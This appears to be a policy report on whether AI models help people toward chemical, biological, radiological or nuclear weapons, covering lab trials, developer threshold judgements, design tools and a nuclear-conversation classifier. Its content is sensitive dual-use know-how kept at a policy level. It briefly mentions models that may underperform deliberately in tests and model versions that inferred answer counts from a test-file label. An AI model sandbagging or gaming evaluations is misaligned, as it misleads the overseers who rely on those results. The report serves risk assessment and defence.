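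The organisers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the assignment. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the usual classifiers. All participants had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody gave them written methods, told them which materials to use or showed them how the machines worked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

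There were five tasks. Three of them, which Hong and colleagues call the core tasks, resemble the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked with a virus that can't reproduce on its own. Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
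| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The main measure, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was completion of all three core tasks. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three, so this measure showed no sign of uplift. The same few people tended to succeed at every task. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at the others, only 1 or 2 percent of each group would have completed all three.

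AI looks more useful on more detailed measures. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. For all but one step, a larger share of the AI group reached it than of the group without AI. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80 percent of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 63 percent of those without. This difference was statistically significant, but it was one of many comparisons and could have appeared by chance. The consistency across steps is better evidence that AI helped people get started and progress further.

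Partial progress could matter for security because a person who gets further in eight weeks may finish in six months, and a real attacker would have no fixed deadline. But an attacker would also have to find a laboratory and materials, which the trial provided, and combine the steps into a complete project, which the trial didn't require.

### What size of effect can the trial exclude?

The AI group completed the core tasks 0.79 times as often as the internet group (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If the true rate for beginners with only the internet is 6.6 percent, the true rate with AI could be from about 1.6 to 17 percent.

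The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models tripled the share of beginners who could complete this work in eight weeks, but it can't rule out a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few completions, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8 percent with the internet alone and 40.4 percent with AI. The ratio of those rates, 2.15, still lies inside the interval. The trial therefore gives stronger evidence that few beginners would finish than that AI didn't help them. METR, an AI evaluation group that worked on the trial, says the result surprised most specialists and forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

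Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that it helps at all at 86 percent. If success at each of the three core tasks were independent, that gain would compound to almost 2.9 over the series. Because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks, the estimate for the whole series is only 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Hong and colleagues designed this analysis after the trial had ended, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

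These effects are far smaller than the hundredfold increase in skilled people in the hypothetical example used earlier to illustrate Amodei's argument. But the trial could not have shown an increase that large, because 6.6 percent of the internet group succeeded, and even a 100 percent success rate with AI would be only about a fifteenfold increase. AI might make a larger difference, or no difference, to harder work that almost no beginner can do unaided, but this trial does not show which.

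### Why do written tests and laboratory results differ?

One reason is that the models gave wrong advice that sounded right. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a new analysis of the laboratory trial's transcripts and notebooks that focused on the DNA task. According to the paper, 56 people in the AI group seemed, from the original data, to have chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle.

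According to the notebooks, however, many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) instead of 21 percent (12 of 56).

Better advice might have changed the result of this task. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If all of them had chosen correctly and 41 percent had then succeeded, about 25 people, or 32 percent of the AI group, would have completed the task, compared with 18 percent of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who recognised the right materials may also have been better at lab work. This was also only one of the three core tasks, so the effect on the whole series could have been smaller.

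Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from a new trial, although the findings concern only the models' advice and don't show what people would do with it.

Beginners also struggle to ask a model good questions. Experts write the questions in tests such as the VCT, using precise technical terms and including the relevant facts. Someone with a failed experiment and little training may not know which facts matter or notice that an answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph would often have shown the problem. People who used AI more weren't more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them,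 while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

Everyday laboratory work is also messier than a test. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, points to failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built around figures from scientific papers may miss. Before their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

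Tacit knowledge explains part of the gap, but the results don't fit the objection neatly. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it requires sterile technique and judging cells by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it anyway, and AI seemed to help most with this task. AI helped least with assembling DNA, where a crucial part of the work is done on a computer. If physical skill were the only obstacle, AI should have helped more with assembling DNA than with growing cells.

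The internet may have supplied some of the missing skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Uplift from AI can therefore be small even when beginners learn a good deal. Still, more than 90 percent of each group failed to complete the core tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) concludes that limited tacit knowledge and practical skill remain significant barriers for non-experts, and describes the laboratory evidence on uplift as mixed.

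The trial's age is its biggest problem for a decision about today's models. Participants began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4 and received GPT-5 only in the last weeks. METR warns that trials like this one may underestimate what people could do with AI in the real world, because many participants are slow to learn how to use it and outside developers may take months to build better tools around a model. METR also acknowledges that trials could overestimate the effect.

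A null result from 2025 is therefore weak grounds for relaxing safeguards on a 2026 model, and a high VCT score doesn't prove that a beginner could do the work. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Repeating it would narrow the uncertainty, and METR suggests doing so about every six months. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of work, but METR considers the shortage of people who can run such studies a bigger obstacle than the money. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models but has not published results.

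## Does AI help experts and states to make worse biological weapons?

General AI models already save trained biologists time and fill gaps in their knowledge outside their speciality, and specialised tools can design proteins and viruses that infect bacteria, which work in the laboratory. Making a weapon worse than any known disease would take much more. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both judged that their newest models fall short of the upper threshold, based on expert opinion and a few indirect tests. Nobody appears to have published a trial with experts comparable to the laboratory trial with 153 beginners.

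### The case for watching experts first

Most of the beginners in that trial never completed the core tasks, but a working virologist already has the skills those tasks require. An expert with a laboratory and years of training may lack only some knowledge from a neighbouring field, which a chatbot can explain in an afternoon.

Experts also get more out of the same model. Anthropic had specialists in biology and chemical defence develop catastrophic scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.1, its strongest public model in September 2026, and they rated the results largely feasible. The company's own science fellows tried to plan a new or enhanced agent with similar instructions, and their plans were rated only marginally feasible. The specialists rated their own work, which weakens the comparison. But Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, while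 others carried them forward.

If experts benefit first, trials with beginners give a late warning. By the time beginners with AI start to succeed, people with partial training may have been getting past their own obstacles for a year or more. Some dangerous people in the past also had scientific training, including the Army scientist blamed for the anthrax letters and the members of Aum Shinrikyo with graduate degrees in science.

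Beginners far outnumber experts. In the invented population used earlier, 1,000 people among a billion adults would commit mass murder with a disease, and on average 0.1 of those 1,000 is an expert. Suppose each beginner has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success and each expert has a 1 in 10 chance. Each group then produces an expected 0.01 successful attacks. If AI triples the beginners' chance and raises the experts' by half, beginners add 0.02 expected attacks and experts add 0.005. Helping experts would still be more dangerous if an expert's attack killed, on average, more than four times as many people as a beginner's, which is easy to believe.

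So the dispute is largely about how much worse an expert's attack would be, and no one has real figures for the calculation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tried to derive a common threshold for AI companies from the same three quantities, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm, but found the biological evidence too thin to support a number.

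### Why help to experts may change little

One answer is that experts need the least help. Anthropic's specialists scored the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in adjacent fields. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert in Anthropic's tests has yet given any model a 4.

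Even so, it isn't well established that experts gain less than beginners. In OpenAI's inconclusive 2024 trial, the biologists gained more from GPT-4 than the students did.

Another of Anthropic's exercises tested whether AI can substitute for a specialist. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and the other three were generalists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely caught up with the specialists.

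That is a striking result for a task that normally calls for a specialist. But all five teams used the model, so the exercise cannot show how much of the result was due to AI, and five is a very small sample. Experts also differ so much that comparing a small group with AI to a small group without it would reveal little. A better trial would have each expert do one task with AI and a matched task without it, in random order, and compare each expert's two results.

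States already have experts, and they have reasons for restraint that AI does not remove because they don't depend on the weapons being hard to make. A contagious weapon can spread back to the country that released it. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons, and a government with missiles or nuclear arms has more predictable ways to threaten an enemy. These reasons did not stop the Soviet Union, which signed the convention in 1972 and went on to run a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Safeguards on commercial chatbots would be a small obstacle to a government like that, since it could train its own model or run an open-weight one.

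The best-supported reply is that someone still has to make a new agent, test it and spread it. A bioengineering researcher writing in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, describes a small biotechnology company that used AI to redesign a harmless gene-therapy virus so that it reached its target tissue in mice. AI shortened the design stage, but the work still took months and the other stages still needed a company. The researcher thinks that manufacturing and animal testing were probably the most expensive steps.

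Some sceptics go further and argue that designing viruses is so hard that AI will add nothing to what the best humans can do. They think that producing a designed virus would take so much top expertise that even a state could not do it. The War on the Rocks article associates this view with Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, two AI experts with experience of synthetic virus design.

Steph Guerra is more worried, and fears that AI will give more people the skill to create a disease like those behind the worst pandemics, which combined lethality, rapid spread and novelty to the human immune system. In a RAND podcast (2026), Guerra notes that the 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people, compared with about 7 million confirmed deaths from COVID-19. The 1918 pandemic shows that a disease on this scale is biologically possible. It is weaker evidence that anyone could design one,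 because a designer would need to combine all three properties, and no computer prediction can confirm how a new virus would spread among people.

The bioengineer takes a middle position, arguing that AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses significantly but can't invent a virus from scratch. If that is right, the near-term danger looks much like the danger from diseases doctors already know, and the main defence is to prepare for those diseases.

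### How do biological design tools differ from chatbots?

A chatbot learns mainly from text and answers in text. A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as DNA sequences or the shapes of proteins, and outputs a predicted shape or a new sequence. Some of these tools work much like chatbots internally. For example, a genome language model learns to predict the next letter of DNA the way a chatbot learns to predict the next piece of a sentence.

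Users of a design tool have to know what to design and how to judge the result, so these tools have mostly helped people with training. Guerra distinguishes the danger that AI makes weapons easier to acquire from the danger that it produces designs not found in nature. Chatbots contribute mainly to the first danger and design tools to the second.

War on the Rocks also notes that the pivotal tools for biological design took a fraction of the resources needed to build the leading chatbots. It concludes that slowing or restricting frontier models would probably hold back biological threats less than cyberattacks.

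That separation is breaking down, because a general model can now run a design tool, read its output and try again. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model could use several families of protein and genome models. SecureBio, which tested Astra before its release, measured how well AI agents can rebuild biological AI models from the papers describing them. On six such tasks, a version of Astra without its safeguards reached 83 percent of the published performance, up from 69 percent for its predecessor. Experts may soon be able to rely on an agent for work that used to require a colleague in machine learning.

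### Genomes written by AI

Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the genome language models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The Hindustan Times reports that 16 of the designs became working viruses that killed *E. coli*. This was the first time generative AI had helped compose a complete, functional genome.

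About 5 percent of the designs worked, and all of those were at least 92 percent identical to a known virus. The natural virus the team used as its model has roughly 5,400 letters of DNA, so a working design could differ from its nearest relative in up to about 430 places. Such a design is much more than a copy, but it still recognisably belongs to an existing family of viruses.

The work is some distance from a weapon. These viruses cannot infect people, and the team removed viruses that infect humans, animals or plants from the training data. Turning the designs into living viruses took a lot of skilled manual work. A phage is also unusually easy to test, because a researcher can add it to a dish of bacteria and see whether they die. Someone designing a human disease would have no such quick check. The War on the Rocks article predicts that the share of working designs will rise, as it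 has in other areas of biological design. That would reduce trial and error but would not solve the problem of testing.

### Proteins designed by general models

Most of the progress in protein design has come from a higher success rate rather than better individual proteins. According to War on the Rocks, about one design in a thousand bound to its target in 2022, and about half did by 2025 with the best specialised tools. To have a 95 percent chance of at least one success, a team would have needed about 3,000 designs at the older rate, which is a job for a large laboratory. At the newer rate it would need five, which a couple of people could manage.

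General models are now used in protein design too. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets in laboratory tests. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in Nature. At that rate, testing 26 designs gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that binds. Specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, so the result is partly due to them.

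Binding is the first step towards many medicines, but a protein that binds to something doesn't necessarily affect it. Unlike a virus, a designed protein also can't reproduce or spread from person to person. The result matters for the upper threshold mainly because a general model did work that used to require specialist tools and some knowledge of how to use them.

### Automated laboratories

If robots could do the lab work, AI would no longer depend on a trained person to do it. Guerra describes AI "co-scientists" that help plan and carry out experiments. These could make research faster and more reproducible but also lower the barriers to dangerous experiments.

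OpenAI has started to test for this. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an exercise by Sequitur Research in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan how to check the results. The exercise was simulated, so it left out the practical problems of real laboratory work. The War on the Rocks author says that growing cells is still so poorly automated that a factory worker would be surprised. The automated laboratories needed for this work exist only as demonstrations, and the author expects them to become more common in the 2030s.

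Until then, the same author argues, a trained technician has to make any AI-designed virus. Tens of thousands of people have the skills, so this is a modest barrier to a determined group. But it does prevent an AI agent from ordering supplies and receiving a finished virus with hardly any human noticing, because a technician knows what is growing in the flask and can refuse to make it or report it. Full automation would remove the need for skill, and nobody would be in a position to refuse or report the work unless the laboratory's owner checked what customers asked it to make.

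### What have developers concluded about the upper threshold?

Anthropic and OpenAI define the upper threshold differently. In Anthropic's current wording, a model crosses it if it can functionally replace scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that completes the whole engineering cycle without a human. A model that greatly helped existing experts but replaced none of them could therefore reach OpenAI's level without reaching Anthropic's.

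When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model did not cross the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold either, because the model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and often made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Reviewers found that some of the model's dose and yield figures were guesses. Anthropic still restricted access to advanced biology in both models.

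In November, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 does not cross the threshold either. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each major model's safety documents, quotes the main evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams using the model had 16 hours to work on research problems, one of which concerned bacteriophages. Graders estimated that reproducing their reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. If 16 hours count as two working days, the model made the teams about seven times as fast. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often cited superficially relevant papers or overestimated how new an idea was.

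Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations that apply for access and offers the general public Claude Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

OpenAI relied more on automated tests. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, it used four tests in which the model predicts the results of biological experiments. OpenAI chose harmless or indirect subjects for them and set a provisional level on each that might indicate a Critical model:

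| What the model predicts | Astra's best score | OpenAI's provisional level |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered shells of a gene-therapy virus will assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which cells a virus can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How bacteriophages will evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra fell short of all four levels, and on the gene-therapy test it did no better than its predecessor. OpenAI admits that the levels are difficult to set. It based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for the evolution test it also used a statistical baseline. The tests also cover only part of what it thinks a new weapon would require. OpenAI names creative ideas as an important bottleneck, but none of the four tests measures creativity.

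OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, includes further exploratory assessments that partly address this. In one, Turner explains, the model invents new methods for computational biology, and originality is graded separately from accuracy. Another uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI again rated the model High, its version of the lower threshold, and not Critical. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 probably doesn't deserve the Critical label but is not confident of this, partly because models may deliberately underperform in tests.

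Google DeepMind does not appear to have published an equivalent judgement on Gemini 4. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework has only one CBRN misuse level, which covers help to people or groups with low to medium resources. That is closer to the lower threshold, so the framework did not require a separate judgement about elite experts or states.

### Would the tests catch a sudden change?

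Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2 but doubts its method. Each new model scores a little higher than the last, and each time Anthropic decides that the score is not yet high enough, without making clear what score would be. Mowshowitz argues that a step change will come at some point, and writes, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

A gradual rise in a model's average score could hide a jump in its chance of completing a project. Suppose a project needs five abilities, and a model succeeds 90 percent of the time at four of them but only 5 percent of the time at the fifth. Its average score is 73 percent, and its chance of completing the project is about 3 percent. If the next model succeeds 80 percent of the time at the fifth, the average rises to 88 percent, which looks like ordinary progress, but the chance of completing the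 project rises to 52 percent.

The weaknesses that Anthropic relies on, poor judgement and a lack of original ideas, could be bottlenecks of this kind, but a capable human can partly make up for them. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that companies keep the two thresholds as red lines and add warning levels between them, based on how far a model has reduced particular bottlenecks. This would at least direct attention to the model's weakest ability instead of its average ability.

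Single tests can mislead too. In September, Astra scored zero on a test of identifying which of five similar proteins binds to a target, but by late November OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 had designed proteins that bound successfully. The two tasks differ, since OpenAI had picked the five candidates to look equally promising, but a reader who took the zero as a measure of protein design in general would have been badly wrong. OpenAI has since retired the test, partly because some versions of the model had inferred from a label in the test files how many answers were correct.

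*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model is probably below the upper threshold but criticises how Anthropic reached that conclusion. The conclusion may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that the human participants in an automated test of RNA sequence design had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability. They are most concerned that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk, although it had given outside groups access to a similar version of the model to assess other dangers.

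OpenAI arranged an outside check on GPT-6.2. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models, with no distinct step change in biological ability. SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report, which it delivered four days before the model's release.

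## How do chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons differ?

Governments group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together because all four can harm large numbers of people indiscriminately. But they differ greatly in what an attacker would need and in how bad an attack could be. A chemical weapon poisons people. A biological weapon uses living organisms, or toxins they produce, to cause disease or death. A radiological weapon exposes people to radiation or contaminates a place, without a nuclear explosion. A nuclear weapon splits or fuses atoms and kills through blast, heat and radiation.

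| Weapon | Main limits on an attacker | Largest plausible harm from one attack | Does the harm spread by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Controlled materials, and producing and releasing enough | Thousands of deaths | No |
| Biological | Laboratory skill | Millions of deaths, if the disease is contagious | Only if contagious |
| Radiological | Access to strong radioactive sources | Probably few deaths, but costly contamination | No |
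| Nuclear | Fissile material, and the industry to produce it | 100,000 deaths or more | No, though it could start a war |

An attacker needs roughly ten times as much of the same chemical to poison ten times as many people. But with a contagious disease, if each patient infects two others, a single case leads to 2,047 cases after ten rounds of infection, however little material the attacker started with. Limits on quantity therefore protect people much better against chemical weapons than against contagious diseases. They still help against biological weapons that don't spread, such as toxins.

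The worst cases in the table have some basis in history. Iraq's chemical attack on the town of Halabja in 1988 killed up to 5,000 people, and the bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed perhaps 140,000 by the end of 1945. No radiological attack has come close to either death toll. In 1987, a discarded medical radiation source killed four people and contaminated about 250 in Goiânia, Brazil. That accident is a guide to the likely harm from a radiological attack.

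Chemical weapons come first when the weapons are ranked by past frequency rather than by the worst case, which would put contagious diseases and nuclear weapons first. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, calculated success rates from the University of Maryland's database of plots by non-state groups. Of 387 chemical plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent, 214 led to its use, but only 11 caused 100 or more casualties. Of 89 biological plots, 23 led to use and none caused 100 casualties. Only 3 of 42 radiological plots led to use, and the worst caused 50 casualties.

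### Does control of fissile material make information unimportant?

Fissile material is the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Producing enough for a weapon takes large industrial plants, which only governments have built. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, gives this as a reason to concentrate on other weapons. It adds that a working nuclear weapon also takes specialised equipment and extensive expertise, and that the information is classified. On this argument, a terrorist group still could not build a bomb if a chatbot explained the physics perfectly.

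Suppose a group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of obtaining enough material and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of turning it into a weapon. Its overall chance is 1 in 100,000. If AI advice raised the 10 percent to 50 percent, the overall chance would rise to 1 in 20,000, and even perfect advice could not raise it above 1 in 10,000. The difficulty of obtaining material therefore limits how much AI advice can increase the group's chance of success.

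Under that ceiling, AI has still made an attack five times as likely. If a successful attack would kill 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths rises from one to five. Although the argument shows that the probability stays low, information could still have value, and a severity-based rule could still justify a safeguard, especially a cheap one.

The argument is weakest for states, because a government can build its own plants and may instead lack technical knowledge. The network run by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so governments have evidently been willing to pay for outside help. But Libya's experience also supports the argument, because the country bought equipment and received a weapon design, yet had not built a weapon when it gave up its programme in 2003.

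An attacker who stole nuclear material wouldn't have to produce it. Gupta and colleagues cite a second, non-public database with 23 known cases in which high-threat nuclear material was stolen or an insider passed it on. Authorities recovered the material in all but four of them (17 percent). That figure isn't a reliable estimate of a thief's chances, because the database can't include thefts that nobody noticed. On the other hand, a theft may involve far less material than a weapon needs. Help with smuggling would also consist of planning and logistics, which don't require classified physics. OpenAI's 2025 definition of nuclear risk includes help with gaining access to a nuclear threat as well as help with developing one.

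Governments that already have nuclear weapons face a separate danger if they use AI in nuclear command. The difficulty of obtaining fissile material and secret knowledge would not prevent an accident there.

### Amazon's study of all four weapons

Most uplift studies have been about biology. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues reported one that covered all four types of weapon, using an Amazon model that had not yet been released. They invited more than 7,000 people and had 527 participants (the group sizes in the results add up to 531).

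For the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. The nuclear scenario had no minimum and a maximum of two courses. Gupta and colleagues excluded complete beginners from the first three scenarios because they would struggle to act on a model's advice, and experts because they could plan an attack without it. The study therefore provides evidence about the lower threshold but almost none about the upper one.

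Within each scenario, the organisers divided participants into three groups. The first planned an attack on day one with an ordinary search engine, then revised the plan on day two with the AI model. The second planned with the search engine and did not return on day two. The third used the model from the start. Day one lasted six hours and day two lasted four. The model appeared under a made-up name so that participants would not recognise it.

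Gupta and colleagues measured two kinds of help separately. To measure help with writing a plan from scratch, they compared the third group's plans with the day-one plans of the other two. To measure help with revision, they compared each plan from the first group before and after its author used the model. Because no group revised its plans with the search engine alone, some of the improvement after revision could come from four more hours of work.

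Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI. Some were scientists, and others knew about terrorist operations or had worked in the military, intelligence or law enforcement. At least two experts from each group scored every plan, and the organisers brought in another if the scores were far apart. The experts rated qualities such as accuracy, completeness and the chance that a step would succeed.

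A gain counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons and equaled at least 10 percent of the scale, or ten percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100. It had to meet both requirements for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. The correction matters because 20 comparisons at the usual 5 percent level have up to a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The size requirement excludes gains that are real but trivial.

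Such a strict rule prevents false alarms but misses some real effects. If a real effect has an 80 percent chance of appearing in each of the two comparisons, and the chances are independent, it will appear in both only 64 percent of the time. Meeting the rule is therefore stronger evidence of danger than failing to meet it is of safety.

| Scenario | AI-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Experts' estimate of successful delivery | Historical benchmark | Material uplift |
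|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear (obtaining and moving material) | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

Only the radiological scenario showed material uplift, which Gupta and colleagues describe as slightly above the threshold. The uplift was clearest in the scientific parts of plans written from scratch. In the chemical scenario, the model improved the operational parts of revised plans but not the scientific parts.

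Expert-level instruction appeared in all four scenarios, well above the 10 percent that the study had set as a warning level. This rating measures the quality of the model's instruction. Uplift can still be small if people can already find most of what they need on the internet, or if they fail to use good advice. A developer who looked only at the quality of answers would have found a problem with all four weapons, although uplift indicated a problem with only one.

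### Why a high score is not a working weapon

Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' opinions about what would have happened. The experts estimated a 21 percent chance of mass casualties for the AI-assisted radiological plans, but none of the 42 real radiological plots caused as many as 100 casualties. Although the real plotters had no such AI model, the gap is so large that the ratings probably aren't reliable as real-world probabilities. The laboratory trials in biology also showed that people can do well on paper and then fail at the practical work.

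When scoring each step, the experts also had to assume that every earlier step had succeeded, and a large enough gain on any one measure could count as material uplift. In a six-step plan, suppose five steps each have a 50 percent chance of success and AI raises the chance for the sixth from 70 to 80 percent. That gain meets the size requirement, but the chance of completing the whole plan rises only from 2.2 to 2.5 percent.

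The historical benchmarks are harder to defend. Gupta and colleagues set each one at the rate at which past plots had succeeded, so the benchmark is highest for chemical weapons, which attackers have used most often. An estimate of 10 percent would exceed the benchmark for radiological weapons but fall far below the one for chemical weapons. This seems backwards if the aim is to catch the most likely attacks. However, the finding of material uplift doesn't depend on these benchmarks, because it comes from comparing the groups.

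In response to the radiological result, Amazon added training examples aimed at the areas where the model had helped and updated its content-screening system before the model's wider release. According to Gupta and colleagues, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when Amazon tested it again, but they give no figures for the second test. They had listed finding out why the model helped in this scenario as a high priority, but the paper does not explain why it did.

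### Toxic molecules from a drug-discovery model

The best-known demonstration in chemistry dates from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Researchers set a drug-design model to favour predicted toxicity instead of avoiding it. It proposed tens of thousands of molecules in less than six hours, according to the 2026 review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*. They included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the work, co-authored by one of the college's academics, a "wake-up call" for drug-discovery companies.

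Nobody made or tested the molecules. Some of the predictions may have been wrong, and a list of candidates can contain far more errors than the model's accuracy suggests. Suppose 1 percent of 40,000 candidates are extremely toxic, and a model correctly flags 90 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of the others. It would flag 2,340 molecules, of which only 360, or 15 percent, would be extremely toxic. Separating these from the false positives would take laboratory work, and the attacker would still have to find one that could be made, produce enough of it and release it effectively.

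von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, replied within weeks that the fear was unreasonable because there are already plenty of chemical warfare agents. The history of chemical plots supports this, since attackers have caused few mass casualties even with agents that chemists have known for decades. A longer list of poisons would not remove the obstacles they met. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* draws a narrower conclusion, that the demonstration showed how easily someone could redirect a tool built for medicine. That conclusion holds whether or not any of the molecules would have worked.

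### A classifier for nuclear conversations

A private company has trouble testing its own model for nuclear risk because it lacks the classified information needed to tell which answers are dangerous. In April 2024, Anthropic therefore began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers from Claude in a secure environment. In October 2024, President Biden called on the department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

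Anthropic announced the next step, a classifier, in August 2025. The NNSA listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic to see it. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA then checked the classifier's labels. Because the prompts were artificial, Anthropic didn't have to show the government its users' conversations.

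Anthropic reports that in this test the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and had an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. These figures imply that just under three quarters of the prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in normal use. With 300 prompts, about 80 would have been harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags none of 80 harmless prompts could still have a true false-positive rate of almost 4 percent.

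Even a much lower false-alarm rate would matter. If a million conversations on nuclear topics included ten harmful ones, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would catch nine or ten real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on a share of real conversations. The classifier flagged some discussions of nuclear weapons that events in the Middle East had prompted. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless.

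The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but the testers' prompts were deliberately alarming, and a careful attacker's prompts would be less alarming. The announcement doesn't include results from the NNSA's tests of Claude itself, so outsiders can't tell how much the model could help with nuclear weapons without the classifier. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

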